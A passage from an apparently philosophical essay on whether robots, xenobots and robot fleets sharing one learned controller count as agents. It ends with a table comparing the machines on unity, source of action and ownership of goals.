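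Popa also asks whether artificial organisms could do something entirely different from what they were designed to do, which would be better evidence of autonomy. There are some signs of this. Kriegman and colleagues found that xenobots gathered loose debris into piles, although nobody had selected the designs for it. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* describes xenobots that assembled copies of themselves from loose frog cells researchers had put in the water. Nobody planned these behaviours, but an unplanned effect isn't necessarily a goal. The lamp robot might sweep dust into a corner even if its designer never thought of it. To find a norm, an experimenter would have to scatter the pile and see whether the xenobots did anything differently because they had failed.

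### One model in many bodies

Several robots can now share one controller, although most arguments about robots assume that each robot has one body and one controller. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes sixteen two-armed robots that share a vision-language-action model, a learned controller that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The robots worked on eight tasks, including restocking groceries. A training system used their attempts and people's corrections to improve the model, then sent it back to the robots. Their average success rate reached 95 per cent.

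There are three candidates for the agent here: each body, the shared model, and the fleet together with its training system.

A body that runs its own copy of the model is the best candidate for the source of a movement. *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, the company Figure's report on its own product, shows two humanoid robots tidying a bedroom and making the bed together. Both run the same model, but they exchange no messages and have no shared planner, and each sees the room through its own cameras. If someone covered one robot's cameras, its partner could respond only to what it saw that robot do. In one of the merged robots, by contrast, a blocked camera could directly change the commands that reach every wheel.

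Apart from any body, the model is a long list of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. Its abilities then depend on the body it controls. *Green-VLA* (2026) presents a single model that can control humanoids, wheeled robots with arms, and arms fixed to a base. The same instruction to fetch a cup would lead to very different movements in each. A fleet can also have more than one model. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, those assigned to the same task share a model, but some may run an older version than others while learning continues.

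The fleet has the best claim to be the thing that learns. Suppose each of sixteen robots makes 100 attempts at a task and the training system gives them all equal weight. The next version of the model then draws on 1,600 attempts, of which any one robot made 100. Other bodies provided

1,500 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 94 per cent

of the experience behind its next movement. If one robot drops a jar and its owners scrap it before the update, the failure may change every robot in the fleet except the one that failed.

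This is awkward for any account that connects a system's goals with how failure affects it, because the system that fails is not the one that learns. Butlin's account would probably still count each body as an agent, as it would the factory copies of a trained robot. Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that either the body or the fleet is an agent, because people chose the tasks and decided what counted as success, and the sharing of experience doesn't sustain the robots. If the training system shut down, all sixteen would go on stacking shelves with the last version they had received.

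### The machines compared

The table sets each machine against the three questions. "Disputed" marks an entry that depends on which account of agency a person accepts.

| Machine | Is it one thing? | Is it the source of its actions? | Are its goals its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged robot | Disputed: it has one controller, but its units don't sustain one another | Yes, through its brain unit | No, people wrote its rules |
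| EcoBot-II | Only mechanically, because people close the loop by feeding it | Yes, when it drives to the light | No, the light does nothing for it |
| EcoBot-III | Disputed: its energy loop is closed, but it can't repair its pumps | Yes, though a track fixes its route | Disputed: it needs food to continue, but only its bacteria are alive |
| Truss Link robot | Disputed: it can replace a part, but only with a finished one | No, an operator directs it | No, the researchers wanted it to grow |
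| Xenobot | Yes, as living tissue that repairs itself | Yes, its own muscle moves it | Disputed: its movement serves the researchers, but its repairs serve itself |
| One robot in a fleet | Only mechanically | Yes, it responds to its own cameras | Disputed: its behaviour comes from learning, but people set the tasks |
| Shared model | Disputed: it has many copies, and their versions may differ | No, it needs a body | Disputed: training shaped it, but people chose what to reward |
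| Fleet and training system | Disputed: its robots share what they learn but don't need one another to work | Disputed: it acts only through separate bodies | Disputed: it learns from failure, but only at tasks that people set |
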